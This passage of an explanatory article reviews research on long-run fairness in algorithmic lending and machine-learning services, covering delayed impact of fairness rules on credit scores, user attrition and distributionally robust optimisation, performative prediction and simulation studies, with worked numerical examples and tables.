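| Equal approval rates, larger group five times as big | 60% | 0 |
| Equal approval rates, larger group nine times as big | 70% | −10.5 |

The same rule can leave a group better off, unchanged or worse off, even though the group's members are the same in every row. Small groups are most at risk because their losses have the least effect on the lender's choice.

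Liu and colleagues prove that equal true positive rates (here, equal approval rates among people who would repay) can also lead to all three results. This rule can reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If most of the group's repayers have excellent scores, a profit-maximising lender may approve few people in the group but nearly all of the group's repayers. Equalising the rates can then mean approving fewer people in the group.

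In this model, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, but the proof applies only when the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. This condition can fail when interest is high. A lender that earns two units on a repaid loan and loses three on a default breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment, so it profits from lending to some borrowers whose scores will fall on average.

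The paper suggests choosing the rule that raises the disadvantaged group's scores most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, this means approving 40% of the smaller group, which costs the lender ten units per 100 applicants from that group. The lender has to know how loans affect scores, which the ordinary fairness rules don't require.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with repayment rates for Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal true positive rates changed it by about as much as maximising profit did, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even, so it approved fewer people overall, and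 none of the rules lowered the average score of Black borrowers.

The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers assumed the score changes and the bank's costs. They also covered only one round of lending, and they expect that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the lending rule. They also found that a fairness rule that raises a group's approval rate is more likely to help when the bank underestimates that group's scores, because the bank would otherwise approve too few of the group's members.

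### Groups that leave when a model serves them badly

Some people don't come back at all. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study services such as speech recognition, where users who meet many errors give up and stop supplying data. The next model then learns less from people like them and serves them worse. For each group,

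users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

where the share who stay falls as the group's average loss rises.

One of their examples is a service that gives everyone the same estimate. The right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, the loss is the squared error, and the share of each group that stays is e^(−loss). If the groups are equal in size, the best estimate is 0, and both have a loss of 1. But suppose chance leaves 165 users in the first group and 135 in the second. Retraining moves the estimate to 0.1, the losses become 0.81 and 1.21, and 44% of the first group stay, compared with 30% of the second. After 100 new users join each group, the first group's share of all users has risen from 55% to 55.3%. It keeps rising in later rounds, and in the long run the service is accurate only for that group.

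The same thing happened in a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size. The model began with similarly high accuracy for both groups. In most runs, accuracy for the group that became the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary retraining.

### Why DRO works for this shift

Hashimoto and colleagues propose DRO over individual records as the remedy. Let α_min be the smallest share of users that any group might have. The designer trains for the worst case over all distributions within a χ² distance of (1/α_min − 1)² from the current data. Each group's own distribution is one of these, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's loss. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore limits every group's loss, even if the designer doesn't know who belongs to which group. In practice, the method ignores people whose loss is below a cut-off and penalises the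 square of the excess for everyone else.

The guarantee can carry over from one round to the next. Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of newcomers, and fewer than 80% of even the better-served group stay each round. If at least 75% of the smaller group stay, and its share starts above 40%, that share can't fall below 40%, so the designer can use the same set in the next round.

Attrition is a policy-induced shift, like the one in case B, where DRO led the lender to predict a 35% default rate and then to cause it. DRO works better for attrition because a bad model changes only the size of each group, whereas the policy in case B changed outcomes within a group. Under attrition, every later population is a mixture of the same groups, so DRO's set still covers each group as long as none becomes too small. Reducing the loss of the worst-served group also keeps its members in the data.

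Simulations support the theory. In the classification task, DRO kept minority accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also built ten autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, training each of five mixes of the two dialects with both methods. About 1,000 online workers used the systems to copy tweets and said whether they would continue to use them. With DRO, median satisfaction among workers who copied African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

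These workers were real, but the experiment assigned them a dialect, and nobody observed whether they later stopped using a system. The team used the survey answers to simulate users leaving. They consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Rounds that are fair one by one

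Equal treatment in every round doesn't guarantee equal treatment over the whole period. Suppose that in its first year a lender approves 50% of the people who would repay in both group A and group B, and in its second year it approves 80%. If each group has 100 such people in the first year, but group A has 100 in the second year and group B has 300, the lender approves 65% of those in group A over the two years and 72.5% of those in group B.

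For *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues built a simulator to study fairness when decisions change the population. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the simulator's four settings: lending, sending inspectors to sites where incidents may occur, college admissions, and giving out vaccines during an epidemic. Valdrighi and colleagues cite the simulations and other work as evidence that imposing fairness in each round may not produce it over the full period and may harm the disadvantaged group. *FairSense* (2025), a study of long-run fairness in several systems, cites an earlier lending model that reached a similar conclusion about equal opportunity.

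A newer simulator gives a reason for the difference. In *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), people apply less often after being refused, and borrowers who repay become wealthier. The lender learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for unfairness that grows while a gap between groups persists and shrinks once the gap closes. When the penalty was for unequal true positive rates, the lender met the target early, the penalty shrank, and the lender went back to maximising profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying.

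Penalising the gap in average wealth worked better. It closed the gap, kept two-thirds of the maximum profit and gave nearly everyone a loan at some point. Palit and colleagues conclude that long-run fairness requires targets for outcomes, though their simulator favours lending. A default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can never make anyone poorer. In Liu and colleagues' model, where a default lowers the borrower's credit score by 150 points, giving nearly everyone a loan could lower a group's scores.

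### Stable models that are unfair

Retraining can settle on a stable model that serves only one group. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove this with an example in which a group disappears from the data. In another example, group sizes stay fixed but applicants change their features to suit the model, and the difference in loss between the groups grows. A stable model fits the remaining people as they now appear, so retraining does not reveal the problem to the lender.

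A natural remedy is to penalise the squared difference between the groups' losses in each round. Jin and colleagues show that this penalty can make the objective non-convex even if the original loss is convex, so the usual convergence theorem no longer applies.

They also argue that repeated DRO can oscillate. In their example, the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and each estimate attracts more of the group it favours. In each round, the designer finds the worst mix of groups for the last estimate and trains on that mix, so the estimate alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. A designer who solved the full worst-case problem, as Hashimoto and colleagues propose, would choose 0 in the first round. Both groups would then have the same loss and equal shares of the population, and the estimate would stay at 0. The oscillation therefore comes only from the shortcut of training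 on the worst mix for the last estimate, though DRO still has no general guarantee of convergence under the usual conditions.

The proposed alternative penalises high losses instead of differences between them:

average loss + ρ · Σ p_s · L_s²

Here p_s is group s's share of the population, L_s is its average loss, and ρ now sets the strength of the penalty. In each training step, a person in group s counts in proportion to 1 + 2ρL_s. With ρ = 1, someone in a group with a loss of 0.4 counts about 1.3 times as much as someone in a group with a loss of 0.2 (1.8/1.4). A second version squares each individual's loss and needs no group labels. A third reweights the groups by their losses in the previous round.

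All three converge to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model, but a stronger penalty makes this condition stricter. If the largest loss, its steepest slope, the smoothness β and the convexity γ all equal 1, the sensitivity ε must be below 1/6 when ρ = 1 and below 1/22 when ρ = 5. A designer may therefore have no guarantee of convergence when the groups respond strongly, which is when a strong penalty is most needed.

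The proof that a stronger penalty never widens the gap covers only two groups whose sizes change but whose members don't, and it assumes that the majority always has the lower loss. In a test on the Kaggle credit data with simulated responses, the version without group labels reduced the gap between age groups the most, and the other two versions changed it only slightly.

### Changing groups until fairness measures agree

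The usual conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity arises because groups have different default rates, so it would disappear if those rates became equal.

Seamus Somerstep, Ya'acov Ritov and Yuekai Sun (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that a policy can make the two measures agree. As Penn and Patty describe the idea, the policy does this by changing the population over time until people in both groups respond alike.

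Penn and Patty doubt that every inequality will fade in this way, so they assume lasting differences between groups. Their method gives the groups different rewards or penalties for the same classification. Suppose that complying with a rule raises a person's chance of a reward from 20% to 80%. A person who cares only about money complies if 0.6 times the reward exceeds the cost of complying. If costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100 in one group and between $0 and $150 in the other, a $100 reward leads 60% of the first group to comply and 40% of the second. The institution has to offer the second group $150 to bring it to 60%.

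Unequal consequences have precedents, such as means-tested benefits and fines that depend on income. The two fairness measures can't show whether such consequences are acceptable here, or whether a policy has helped anyone. A lender could make the measures agree by helping the riskier group to repay, or by charging the safer group so much that it defaults just as often.

Resolving the conflict this way also requires people to change their actual behaviour. If applicants only change their features to look better, their default rates differ as much as before and the conflict remains.

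### When a fairer policy is also better for the lender

Before deployment, a lender usually has to give up some profit to make its policy fairer. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask when this trade-off disappears after borrowers' scores have changed. They build a range of policies by varying the weight of fairness relative to the lender's loss. They then let each policy change the scores of the people it judges, and compare the policies on the resulting populations.

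Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs five, as in the main experiment. The lender then breaks even on applicants with an 83% chance of repaying. If such an applicant repays, their score rises. Suppose their chance of repaying the next loan is then 90%, so that loan earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 units on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Approving the applicant now therefore adds an average of 0.83 × 0.4 = 0.33 units later, while refusing them adds nothing. Approving someone slightly below the break-even point loses the lender almost nothing now and offers nearly the same later gain.

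A fairness rule that lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold therefore moves the lender towards these better long-run decisions. The result is clearest if fairness means reducing the refusal rate of the worst-off group, because the lender doesn't have to refuse anyone it would otherwise have approved. If fairness means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group, and the loss from those refusals can outweigh the gain.

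The team simulated 500,000 applicants from the same credit-score data that Liu and colleagues used. Defaulting lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, and being refused a loan lowered it by 50. With no weight on fairness, the score threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The table uses the first definition of fairness. For every weight below the one shown, some fairer policy gave the lender no greater loss.

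| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With a 75-point gain and the second definition, the threshold for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness increased. The lender then lost more on white applicants, who made up 88% of the total, than it gained on Black applicants, and its loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

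These comparisons count the lender's costs only after scores have changed, so they leave out its losses on the first round of extra loans. Those losses are tiny for applicants just below the break-even point but grow as the threshold falls. In addition, the lender benefits only if borrowers who repay come back to it. If a rival offers them a better rate, as in case A, the rival benefits instead.

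### When the lender gains because applicants get worse

The result can be much less benign if the lender measures its loss by the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Repaying a loan doesn't change a person's chance of repaying the next one, but defaulting lowers it to 30%. If the lender refuses applicants with a 50% chance, they stay at 50%, and its next decisions about them will be wrong half the time. If it approves them, half of them default. It then refuses those who defaulted and is wrong about only 30% of them, so its error rate across the whole group falls to 40%.

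Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending where scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the weight on fairness increased, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their chances of repaying fell. The lender became more accurate only because these applicants were now less likely to repay. This is a form of steering, caused here by a fairness rule. A lender that measured its performance by profit on approved loans saw no such improvement.

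### How much depends on the assumed dynamics

The conclusion from the worked example of equal approval rates can easily change. The table below keeps the same applicants and approvals but changes what happens to scores. The second column uses Liu and colleagues' assumptions. The third halves the penalty for default, and the last adds the 50-point refusal penalty used in Valdrighi and colleagues' main experiment.

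| Share of smaller group approved | Default −150, refusal 0 | Default −75, refusal 0 | Default −150, refusal −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fairness rule) | +10.5 | +12.0 | −29.5 |
| 40% | +12.0 | +18.0 | −18.0 |
| 60% | 0 | +15.0 | −20.0 |
| 70% | −10.5 | +10.5 | −25.5 |

With the smaller penalty for default, none of these approval rates lowers the group's average score. If applicants also lose points when they are refused, approving 70% of the group is better for its scores than having no fairness rule. Anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying can then expect a better score from a loan than from a refusal, so wider lending looks much better than in the original model.

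A deeper disagreement concerns what a higher score means. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that 75 extra points make a borrower more likely to repay the next loan. Palit and colleagues keep each person's chance of default fixed in their experiments, however wealthy the person becomes. A score can also rise while someone's ability to repay stays the same, as in the feature feedback loops that Pagan and colleagues describe. If the applicant at the 83% break-even point still has an 83% chance after repaying, the next loan also breaks even and the lender's 0.33-unit gain disappears. (Repayment could still help the lender to pick out the more reliable applicants at each score, but that gain would come from better information and not from any change in the people.)

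The number of rounds matters too. Liu et al. and Valdrighi et al. study a single change in scores, while the effects that Hashimoto et al. describe may take hundreds of rounds to appear. A lender that retrains once a year will never go through 300 rounds under constant conditions.

### Evidence from the field

None of these studies followed real applicants through repeated decisions under different fairness rules. Their evidence consists of real credit scores and repayment rates from one period, a survey of people who tried an autocomplete system, and simulations built on such data. *FairSense* acknowledges that the quality of its results depends on its model of the environment, and compares them with earlier analyses instead of real outcomes. Pagan and colleagues object more broadly that proposals for long-run fairness rely on ad hoc models whose assumptions are hard to compare.

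Standard credit datasets record each person only once, under a single approval rule. To study long-run harm by experiment, a lender would have to use rules it expects to hurt a protected group, which Palit and colleagues consider unethical and incompatible with fair-lending law.

A lender could measure some of the missing quantities without such an experiment. It could track the later credit scores of people just above and just below its existing cut-off, who are similar except that only some of them got a loan. Making this comparison separately for each group would show how a loan changes that group's scores near the cut-off. If the lender also recorded who repaid their next loan, from any source, it could test whether a higher score reflects a real change in the borrower. But the comparison would reveal little about people far below the cut-off, whom a strict fairness rule might require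 the lender to approve, and it would leave out anyone who has stopped applying for loans.
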